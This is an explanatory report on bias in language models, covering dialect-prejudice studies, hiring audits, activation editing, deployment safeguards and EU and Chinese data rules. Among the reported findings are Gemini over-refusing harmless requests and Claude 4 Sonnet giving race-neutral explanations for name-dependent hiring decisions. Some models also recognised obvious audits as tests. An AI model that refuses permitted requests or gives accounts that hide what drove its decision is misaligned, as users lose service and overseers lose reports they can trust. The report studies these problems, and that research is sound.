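The best-known evidence for hidden bias comes from *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers adapted a linguistics experiment in which people hear the same message in two dialects and describe each speaker. They gave language models 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into mainstream English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The prompts never mentioned race. The researchers measured how likely each model was to describe the writer as, for example, intelligent, lazy or aggressive. They got similar results with unpaired tweets, which are less controlled but closer to real life.

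In tests of 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the models associated African American English with adjectives more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans recorded since 1933 in a well-known series of surveys. They also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used mainstream English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% of cases with mainstream English.

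Hofmann and colleagues tested whether human feedback reduces bias by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without such feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

| What the prompt revealed | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| That the person was African American | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Only a text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

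Training with human feedback was associated with a large reduction in bias when the prompt named the group, but with no significant change when the prompt indicated the group only through dialect. Hofmann and colleagues suggest this is because common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

This comparison involves only one pair of models, which may differ in other ways, and a small improvement in the dialect results could have gone undetected. But the finding of dialect prejudice is robust. The researchers also tested other dialects, such as Appalachian English, and text with random errors. They concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

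### Do newer models still do this?

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Törnberg inserted names into 211 short biographies and asked yes-or-no questions about each person, such as whether the person was hireable. Separately, he wrote 15 short introductions in both mainstream and African American English and asked many of the same questions. The table shows how much the share of "yes" answers differed, on average, from the share for White names or mainstream English.

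| Question | Arab names | Black names | African American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person hireable? | +7.6 points | +3.1 points | −30.5 points |
| Is this person self-disciplined? | −2.6 points | −6.0 points | −14.8 points |

All 19 models favoured Arab and Black names when asked about hiring, but all 19 also rated the introductions in African American English as less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers correct the biases that outsiders can most easily check. Anyone can swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" on a CV, but dialect is harder to test, and few people ask a model about self-discipline.

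This explanation is plausible, but Törnberg did not test the base models, so he cannot show that post-training caused the preference for minority names. The effects of names were also small. Only 116 of 2,964 comparisons were statistically significant after he corrected for the number of tests, although the direction of the effects was mostly the same across models.

The dialect effects were much larger, but informality may explain part of them. Törnberg produced the African American English versions by applying a list of grammatical features. A model might also mark down an introduction in informal mainstream English, and including such introductions would have shown how much of the 30-point gap was due to the dialect itself.

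*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reused the 2,019 pairs of tweets to test Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each model gave ratings from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and rudeness. All three favoured mainstream English when they rated the tweets separately, and the bias generally grew when they rated both versions together. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 52% larger. Employers who use a model to rank applicants are asking for this kind of comparison, so tests that present one applicant at a time may underestimate the bias.

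When the prompt named the dialects in these side-by-side comparisons, the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT model grew. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also reports more bias when a prompt labels someone a dialect speaker than when it shows the dialect in use. Both results differ from Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models were more positive when a prompt named African Americans. Post-training may have taught models to be careful about race but not about the names of dialects. If so, post-training can leave a bias uncorrected even when it is easy to see.

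Kondapally and colleagues also tried to correct the problem by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to give each African American English tweet the score it had given the mainstream version. When the model rated tweets separately, as it had in training, the gap between dialects shrank for about half of the 12 traits, though the paper gives conflicting accounts of which ones. When the model compared tweets side by side, the gap grew for eight traits. The model had apparently learned to adjust its answers to one kind of question rather than to disregard dialect in general.

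### Job applicants in realistic conditions

Tests on job applications show that a correction for bias can easily fail when the situation changes. Earlier studies had found that models treated applicants almost equally if the prompt told them not to discriminate. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) repeated such tests with real CVs from information technology workers, changing the names to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They included one of four instructions against bias in every prompt.

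With a simple prompt, four open models had racial gaps of less than 2 percentage points in the share of applicants they would interview. Karvonen and Marks then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when given a description of Meta.

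The gaps consistently favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. They were about as large after the researchers deleted the phrases about valuing diversity from the description of Meta, which suggests that those phrases were not the main cause.

Small changes in the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering eliminated the racial gap, but the gap came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

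In one condition, Claude 4 Sonnet selected Black and female applicants for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Karvonen and Marks examined the 63 CVs for which its decision depended on the name, and found that its explanations gave ordinary reasons and never mentioned race or gender.

### Editing the model's activations

Karvonen and Marks then tried to stop the models from using race and gender at all. They gave each open model descriptions of people who differed only in race or gender, and averaged its activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction, **u**, which they adjusted and scaled to length 1. The position of an activation **v** along this direction is **v** · **u**. If *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions, the edit replaces **v** with

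**v**′ = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

Suppose White applicants average 3 along the race direction and Black applicants average 1, so *b* is 2. An application at 2.7 moves down by 0.7, and one at 1.2 moves up by 0.8. Every application ends up at 2, so the model can't use their positions along this direction to distinguish them. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer and token. Ordinary steering pushes all activations the same way and could favour the other group.

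The edit kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked on CVs that had no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black or mostly White college, although the researchers had found the race direction using different material. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. A cruder edit that moved every application to 0 instead of the midpoint badly damaged two of the models.

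The edit comes closer to removing bias than an instruction does, because it takes away information that the model would otherwise use in its decision. But, like steering, it leaves the weights unchanged, and other directions may carry information about race or gender. The researchers tested only Black and White applicants, and only men and women. An employer that rents a closed model would need the provider to make the edit.

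### Is suppression good enough?

A biased association in a model harms a job applicant only if it affects a decision. If the model ranks accountants without bias under all the conditions in which an employer uses it, the employer has little reason to care whether the association remains in the weights. Removing such associations completely may even be undesirable in a general-purpose model, since moderators need the model to recognise stereotypes.

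This defence of post-training is strongest for a narrow and stable use. A company that always asks the same question in the same format can test that format thoroughly and correct what it finds. The defence is much weaker for the developer of a general-purpose model, who has to anticipate every cue and every kind of prompt. In these studies, a company description, a request to compare two people and a change of dialect each brought out bias that simpler tests had missed or underestimated. Further training can also weaken a correction, as it weakened safety training.

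But the idea that bias from pretraining remains after post-training and can resurface fits only some of the evidence. It fits the findings on dialect, where models repeat stereotypes that are common on the web and that developers seem to have done little to correct. In hiring tests that used names, however, the models favoured Black applicants, whereas a bias left over from pretraining would be expected to work against them, as employers' bias tends to do. More likely, post-training overcorrected for names. If so, training a model harder against discrimination by name might widen that gap, and would not help people who write in a dialect.

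To find out where these gaps come from, researchers would have to give the same job applications to a base model and to each version its developer saved during post-training. Open models such as Olmo make this possible, but none of these studies did it.

Averages can hide bias. In Törnberg's tests, a Black name raised the share of "hireable" answers by 3 percentage points, and African American English lowered it by about 30. If these effects add up and one in ten Black applicants writes in the dialect, the average gap between Black and White applicants would be close to zero. The model would pass an audit that compared only averages, even though it slightly favoured most Black applicants and heavily penalised the rest.

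## Can bias be handled where the model is used?

An employer that pays to use a language model still writes the instructions, chooses the tasks and decides what to do with the answers. These controls can reduce bias in a particular use, but they depend on the employer knowing what to look for, and some unfairness appears only when many employers use similar models.

### What each tool can detect

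| Tool | What it works from | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The task and the rules that the deployer writes down | Whether the model follows them |
| Guardrail | One input or output at a time, and a list of harms | Differences in how the model treats two people |
| Hiding protected attributes | Names, ages, photographs and other listed details | Clues in the rest of the text |
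| Task-specific testing | The model's answers to chosen test cases | Groups, prompts and situations outside the test |
| Human review | The cases that reach the reviewer | Patterns across cases, and people the model has already screened out |
| Limits on use | The declared purpose | Uses that nobody declares |

Like toxicity classifiers, guardrails can easily miss unequal treatment that is politely worded. A deployer that switches guardrails may also end up blocking quite different text. Stranisci and colleagues compared three guardrails and found that all three flagged mentions of women and transgender people more often, but Llama Guard's agreement with the other two was low, with kappa values of only 0.30 and 0.34.

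### How far instructions reduce discrimination

Deployers give a model standing instructions in a system prompt, which takes priority over what users type. The provider may have added its own instructions first. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, point out that each party usually sees only the part it wrote. They told six commercial models, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, that the user belonged to one of 50 groups. All six models described people in a more biased way when this information was in the system prompt. A deployer that describes its customers there to get more relevant answers might accidentally make the model's descriptions more biased.

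Anthropic published an early test of instructions against discrimination. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no questions about a person, such as whether to approve a mortgage, grant parole or make a job offer. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. They varied the person's age, gender and race to produce 9,450 prompts, and recorded the probability *p* that Claude 2.0 would answer "yes".

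Their discrimination score compares each group with white men aged 60, whose probability is *p*₀:

score = ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] − ln[*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

A score of 0 means no difference. If the model answers "yes" for the comparison group half the time, a score of 1 means it answers "yes" for the other group 73% of the time.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and it disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race and gender were smaller when the prompt gave only a name. Tamkin and colleagues then tried adding instructions. One of the best stated that discrimination was illegal, and another told the model to decide as if the prompt left out the personal details. These cut the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into about 54%. The new decisions correlated with the original ones at about 0.92, so the model still gave different answers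 in different cases.

The questions had no correct answers, so this correlation cannot show whether the decisions were good. Rewriting the questions in another style, such as a more emotional one, changed the score about as much as the choice of instruction did.

Later work found problems with the test. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that five of the 70 questions break the method's assumptions, and that the wording sometimes changes along with the person's race or gender. Some of the measured bias may therefore come from the model that wrote the prompts. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes a rerun on two other models in which none of 14 comparisons between groups was statistically significant. On one of the models, Llama 3.1, changing the person's demographic details had no more effect than paraphrasing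 the question. The rerun shows that such tests need a comparison with harmless changes such as paraphrasing, but it doesn't overturn the result for Claude 2.0.

The instructions were also fragile. Karvonen and Marks found that similar instructions worked in short prompts but failed once the prompt included realistic details about the employer.

### Hiding names and other attributes

Removing names from applications still leaves clues to an applicant's background. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) used 4,000 versions of 100 neutral CVs, with details typical of four ethnic groups in Singapore and of men and women. The languages an applicant spoke were enough to infer ethnicity, while hobbies and activities gave clues to gender. Employers could delete those details too, but a second language may be a qualification for the job.

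Applicants' own use of AI can add clues to their gender. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) reports that German CVs written by language models still contained signs of gender after the researchers anonymised them and made the wording gender-neutral.

A model that could infer someone's ethnicity doesn't necessarily use it, and *Beyond the Name* (2026) treats inference and use as separate questions. But unequal results can occur even when the input contains nothing obviously personal. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million job applications that went through pymetrics, a company whose software scores applicants on how they play online games. Its models were not language models. Pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model it builds, but in 10.6% of positions the pass rate for Black applicants was significantly lower than that of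 the most successful group, and less than four-fifths of it.

Employers also need the information they hide from the model, because they cannot compare results for Black and White applicants without knowing each applicant's race. About 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not stated their race. An employer can keep records of race for testing without passing them to the model.

### Testing the actual task

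Testing a model by swapping names on otherwise identical applications is inexpensive and needs no records of real applicants' race, but the results soon go out of date. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications. The one model from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 percentage points, but the direction reversed in later generations. An employer therefore has to repeat its tests whenever the provider updates the model.

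It also has to choose which groups to test. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026) found that 29 models tended to favour women and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones. A test limited to race and gender would miss the penalty for disabled candidates.

The design of a bias test can affect a model's choices as much as the applicants' demographics do. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, changing only the person's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The models favoured whichever candidate came first, and this effect was as large as any demographic effect in the study, so an employer should at least shuffle the order of candidates. The models also nearly always recognised an obvious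 test as a test, which makes it harder to know whether they would treat real applicants the same way.

The wording of a job advert can change which candidates a model favours. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive wording led models to favour non-White candidates over White ones, while language about cultural fit disadvantaged non-White candidates. A model's provider cannot test every advert in advance, but an employer can test its own adverts and rewrite them.

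Averages across jobs can hide disparities in individual jobs. Over all positions in the pymetrics data, the pass rate was 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for White applicants. The ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths (0.80) threshold, even though about a quarter of applications from Black applicants were for positions that fell below it. A company that uses one model for many jobs should therefore test each job separately.

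### Human review and limits on use

Reviewers can catch an obvious mistake in a single application, but they may never see the applicants a model rejects. The average position in the pymetrics data attracted 2,404 applications, too many for people to read, and the software recommended against about 42% of them.

Reviewers may also adopt the model's bias. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from each group at equal rates. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes research in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI. But people can trust an AI less than an expert and still follow it most of the time. Review would be more useful if reviewers also judged a random sample of rejected applications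 before seeing the model's recommendations.

The remaining option is not to use a model for the decision. Tamkin and colleagues state that Anthropic does not permit automated decisions in the high-risk uses they studied. They add that good scores on their test would not justify such uses and that adding a human adviser is not a sufficient safeguard. A ban keeps the model's bias out of the decision only if deployers obey it, and it leaves the decision to people, who have their own biases.

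### Can a general-purpose model be fair in every use?

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that providers cannot supply a model that is already fair, because the usual definitions of fairness either make no sense for a general-purpose model or are impossible to meet in practice. If they are right, more of the work of handling bias falls to deployers.

One definition is fairness through unawareness, which requires that a model receive no sensitive attributes, such as gender. The developer of a lending model that uses tabular data can delete the gender column, but the results may still look unfair. When married couples complained that the Apple Card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, Goldman Sachs, the bank that ran the card, replied that it did not base decisions on gender.

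A language model's training data has no such column. References to gender, religion and nationality appear throughout ordinary text, and models can guess a writer's age, location and gender from Reddit posts. Removing these clues would also damage the text. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has an easy time in South America because she grew up in Portugal. Without the word "Portugal", readers lose the hint that she went to Brazil. Outsiders also could not check whether the developer had removed all the clues.

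Group parity is a different kind of definition. Its simplest version, demographic parity, requires a model to say "yes" equally often to each group. If *x* stands for the content of an application, a group's rate is

P(yes | group) = Σₓ P(yes | *x*) × P(*x* | group)

The first factor on the right describes the model, and the second describes the people who apply, whom the provider doesn't choose. Suppose a model recommends 80% of applicants with an accounting qualification and 20% of those without one. In a city where half the male applicants and half the female applicants have the qualification, it recommends 50% of each group. In another city, 60% of the male applicants and 40% of the female applicants have it, so the same model recommends 56% of the men and 44% of the women.

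A model could satisfy demographic parity everywhere only if it gave every application the same chance of being recommended. If any two applications had different chances, there could be a city where all the men sent the one with the higher chance and all the women sent the other. Anthis and colleagues cite a more general proof that no useful model can be fair across all populations. Other versions of group parity require equal error rates, or recommendations that are equally reliable for each group, and earlier research showed that a model usually cannot meet all of these requirements at once.

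Different uses call for different treatment of the same attribute. Gender should not affect a loan decision, but sex and pregnancy can be essential to a medical one. Removing every attribute that is sensitive in some use would leave a model with too little information for most tasks. Combining fair parts also does not guarantee a fair system, so a provider could not solve the problem by certifying each component.

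Anthis and colleagues propose more modest goals. Providers would share information about how people use their models, researchers would work with affected people to design tests for particular uses, and AI would help extend those tests to far more situations than people could cover by hand.

A provider could reply that nobody needs a guarantee for every use. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically or measure how closely a real model could approach fairness. Some useful standards also don't depend on who applies. For example, a model whose answers never change when a name is changed meets that standard in both cities. A general-purpose model can also use context, so it might learn to ignore sex when assessing a loan and consider it when assessing a symptom. Anthis and colleagues themselves suggest that models may eventually follow a general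 instruction to apply the right standard in each context.

This reply shows that providers can do something about bias, but it does not refute the main claim. A prompt seldom describes the whole pool of applicants, and people disagree about which standard of fairness is right. A provider can make a model fairer in many uses, but it cannot truthfully sell the model as fair without specifying which uses it means.

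### Google's correction for diversity

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that generated images of people. Gizmodo (2024) reported outrage over pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over Gemini's apparent refusal to show white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people about three weeks after the launch.

Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president at Google, explained what had happened in a blog post (Raghavan (2024), *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*). Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users live all over the world, and someone who asks for a picture of football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended,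 and refused some harmless requests.

The correction was reasonable for requests that did not specify the people's ethnicity. It failed because Google also applied it where the prompt or history had already determined their ethnicity. As both provider and deployer, Google had access to the model, but it lacked a way to tell the two kinds of request apart, and its testing before launch did not prevent the failure.

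The same mistake can occur in text. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the United States military draft, which applies to men but not women. A model that treats the sexes alike would describe the law wrongly. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions, some of which required distinguishing between groups in this way, and concluded that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at drawing such distinctions.

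A company can at least withdraw a late correction quickly. Google could switch off a feature within weeks, whereas a similar mistake in pretraining data might have required a new model. But a general rule added late can affect millions of requests that its designers never considered.

### Who is able to correct what?

Deployers know their own use of a model best, but many lack the data to detect bias in that use. Suppose a model recommends 50% of male applicants and 45% of female applicants. A company would need about 1,560 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with a standard statistical test. A firm that hires three accountants a year won't have that many. It can instead swap the names on test applications and compare the model's responses, but this takes skill and would not reveal bias that comes from dialect or career breaks.

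Providers have the skill and the access, but they usually don't know what instructions a customer wrote or whom it hired. Neumann and colleagues add that companies along the chain may define fairness in conflicting ways, and that deployers often don't know a model's limitations.

It would make sense for providers to test common uses such as hiring, publish the results for each group and warn customers about prompt changes that bring bias back. Deployers could then concentrate on their own adverts, applicants and outcomes. If providers left everything to deployers, thousands of firms would have to find the same fault separately, and most could not fix it.

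### When every employer uses a similar model

A biased recruiter can turn someone away from one company, but a biased model may turn the same person away from many. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation. They measure it as

*H* = share of people whom every decision-maker rejects / share expected if the decisions were independent

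If three employers each independently reject half of all applicants, 12.5% of applicants are rejected by all three. If the employers use the same model with the same criteria, 50% are rejected by all three, so *H* is 4.

To test whether shared data causes this, the researchers trained simple models to predict facts such as whether a person had a job or health insurance. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different people's records from the same source. The two sets of models were almost equally accurate, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The overlap in failures was also greater for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit by race could miss it.

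Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects on how much classifiers' failures overlapped. Image classifiers built on CLIP had less overlap than those trained from scratch. Among language classifiers built on RoBERTa, the overlap was greatest when the researchers left the original weights unchanged and trained only a final layer.

Among real applicants in the pymetrics data who applied for ten positions, the software recommended against 4% all ten times, more than chance would predict. By contrast, in an earlier study of 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies, the rate of repeated rejection was about what independent decisions would produce.

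Choosing different language models helps less than employers might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of tests, compared with 33% by chance. This agreement was higher between more accurate models. The researchers also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms decided independently, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but when they used a variety of language models, about 20% got none.

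Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. Similar models can also benefit other applicants, because firms still have the same number of jobs to fill. In the simulation, people who received offers tended to get several and could choose the job they liked best. Being able to apply to only a few firms was also less of a disadvantage.

Post-training seems to increase the overlap. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose between pairs of applicants for 76 occupations. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine models usually preferred the other applicant. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%, mostly because the post-trained models agreed more about qualifications. But post-training also lowered older applicants' chances in eight of the ten models. As a result,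 the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of applicants aged 45 to 58, compared with 14.5% of those aged 22 to 35.

An employer that tested its own model might find a modest preference for younger applicants, but it could not tell that other employers' models were rejecting the same people. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators run standard tests across firms to measure how closely their decisions match, and that developers stop relying on the same public datasets for post-training.

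## What do European and Chinese rules demand of training data?

The EU's AI Act places its main bias requirements on companies that build systems for sensitive uses such as hiring. Developers of general-purpose models mostly have to document their data. Chinese standards limit how much harmful content the training data may contain. Neither set of rules specifies how much text by or about any social group a general-purpose model should learn from. Copyright law also makes broad coverage harder.

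### The EU's separate duties for systems and models

The EU's 2024 AI Act distinguishes AI models from the systems that companies build with them. It classes some systems, including software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, as high-risk because they can seriously affect people's safety or rights.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets the data rules for high-risk systems. Their training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Providers must also look for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures to prevent and reduce them. These duties concern unequal treatment more than offensive language. The provider of a hiring tool trained on polite but sexist staff appraisals could breach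 them even if a toxicity classifier flagged nothing.

Article 53 sets different duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Annex XI requires the technical documentation to explain how the provider obtained, selected and filtered the data, and what methods it used to detect unsuitable sources and "identifiable biases, where applicable".

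Article 53 therefore requires providers to describe their checks for bias, but it doesn't require the data to be representative or set a standard that the checks must meet. A provider could comply whether it kept every slur or used a blocklist. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't need the technical documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the legal definition of systemic risk, which includes effects on fundamental rights that can spread widely through products built on a model. Discrimination by a model that thousands of employers use may still fall outside this definition, because the risk must also be specific to the capabilities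 of the most advanced models, and much smaller models have similar biases.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, does mention data cleaning by name. It bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if they lack adequate safeguards. Its preamble lists data cleaning as one possible safeguard, alongside training a model to refuse, guardrails and limits on use. Providers may choose whichever measures are reasonable and effective for their system, which leaves open the choice between filtering data and correcting a model later. The ban concerns illegal images and gives no guidance on bias.

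### When a general-purpose model becomes part of a hiring tool

Suppose a software firm rents a general-purpose model and builds a tool that ranks applicants for accountant jobs. The firm is the provider of a high-risk system, and the employer that buys the tool is its deployer. Article 10 applies to the software firm, which has probably never seen the data used to pretrain the model.

The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Read literally, this definition includes the web pages on which the rented model was pretrained, but the firm can't examine billions of pages it has no access to. To fill this gap, the Act requires the model's provider to tell the firm what kinds of data it used and how it curated them, and Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs.

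The firm could not tell from a description of the filters whether the model gives lower scores to applicants with certain names. It would have to test the finished tool, and could check any examples it used for fine-tuning. If it found a bias that came from pretraining, it could try to correct the tool's output, but the Act gives the model's provider no equivalent duty to change the pretraining data.

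An employer can also become a provider without intending to. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The intended purpose is the use the original provider specifies in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A company that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants may therefore have to meet data rules that even specialist software firms will find difficult.

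These duties do not apply yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union attributed the postponements to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

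The European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents disabled people's organisations, opposed the delay. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, EDF points out that AI systems can already influence who gets a job or a benefit, and will keep doing so without the full protections of the Act. Existing laws against discrimination still apply, but they don't oblige the maker of a hiring tool to examine its training data in advance.

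### Using sensitive data to find bias

Employers need to know applicants' ethnicity to compare results across ethnic groups. But ethnicity, like religion, health and sexual orientation, is a special category of data under EU data protection law, which generally forbids organisations to process such data without a specific exception. Sex and age are not special categories. The original AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to detect and correct bias.

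Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It extends the exception to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. An employer can use it to test a hiring tool for bias, and the developer of a general-purpose model can use it to test or correct the model. The European Union reasoned that deployers can cause bias too, and that systems outside the high-risk category, such as tools that score permit applications, can also exclude people.

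The processing must be strictly necessary to find and correct biases of the kinds that Article 10 covers. The text in Osborne Clarke's copy also sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents that access.
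- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

Some of these conditions make bias testing harder. An employer would have to explain why tests with synthetic data, such as swapping the names on invented applications, were insufficient. It could reasonably answer that these tests miss bias linked to dialect or career breaks. The ban on sharing seems to prevent the employer from sending applicants' ethnicity to the model's provider, which may be the only company able to correct the model. Deleting the data protects applicants, but it could force the employer to collect the data again when the provider updates the model.

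Balancing pretraining data by ethnicity or religion would be harder to justify. The developer would have to label huge numbers of people who have never dealt with it, and show that this was strictly necessary. The Act separately bans systems that use biometric data to infer people's race, religion or sexual orientation, but it exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired datasets such as images. The ban therefore wouldn't stop a developer from balancing photographs, though data protection law might.

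Article 4a states that its wider permission creates no obligation to look for bias. EDF objects to letting many more organisations process sensitive data without people's consent while the duty to test for bias still falls mainly on providers of high-risk systems. EDF also argues that the safeguards are weak because organisations would largely decide for themselves what data they need. It worries that companies will use recordings of sign language or atypical speech to improve their products without paying the people who supplied them.

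EDF reports that Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and national human rights institutions, warned that the change could normalise the large-scale collection of sensitive data. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked lawmakers to exclude children's data, but Article 4a does not exclude it.

The worry about oversight is well founded, because an organisation can start processing the data on its own judgement. The same amendment also makes it harder for equality bodies to investigate, since they must now request documents about high-risk systems through the product safety authority instead of directly from the company. But discrimination against disabled applicants is difficult to detect in real hiring decisions without knowing who is disabled, so forbidding use of the data would also do harm. Lawmakers could have paired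 the permission with a duty to test, so that people at least got something in return for the loss of privacy.

### China's limits on harmful content

China has a binding regulation and several more detailed standards. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to prevent discrimination at every stage, including the selection of training data. The grounds they list are race, ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession and health. Providers must also work to make their data more accurate, objective and diverse. The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not seem to apply to a hiring tool that a company develops for its own use.

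A national committee on cybersecurity standards, TC260, turned these principles into numbers in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard with the same title replaced that document in practice from November 2025. It is officially a recommended standard, but regulators can use it when providers register their services. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) sets out these steps for training data:

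1. Before collecting data from a source, the provider checks a random sample. A source can be a web domain, a supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider must not collect from that source.
2. After collecting the data, it checks another sample from each source and applies the same 5% limit.
3. It filters all the training data with methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks.
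4. In a final assessment, people inspect at least 4,000 random items, and software checks at least 10% of the data. At least 96% of the items in the manual check and 98% in the automated check must be clean.

The 2024 document required the final assessment, whereas the 2025 standard puts it in an appendix "for reference". But a companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), includes the same thresholds in its assessment method.

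A random sample of 4,000 gives a fairly precise estimate of how much of a collection is harmful. If the inspectors made no mistakes, a collection that was 3.5% harmful would pass the manual check about 96% of the time, while one that was 4.5% harmful would pass only about 7% of the time. Whether inspectors and classifiers would agree on what to count as harmful is a harder question.

The "illegal and unhealthy" category covers 29 kinds of risk, nine of which are types of discrimination. The others include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, pornography, and violations of copyright or privacy. The limit doesn't measure bias, because a source could exceed 5% through political content alone.

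The 2025 standard also recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 100 for each type of discrimination and 200 for each of eight other risks, most of them political. This library would be far longer than the C4 blocklist, but like that list, it would match words regardless of context.

### What the Chinese limits mean for broad data

The 5% limit can exclude a whole source because of a small part of it. For example, on a forum where members of a minority describe their lives, 6,000 of the 100,000 posts might quote abuse the members have received. If the checkers count those posts as discriminatory, the provider loses the other 94,000 as well. The standard's list of discriminatory content makes no explicit exception for testimony or news reports. A filter that judged each post separately would still remove some harmless ones, but could keep most of the forum.

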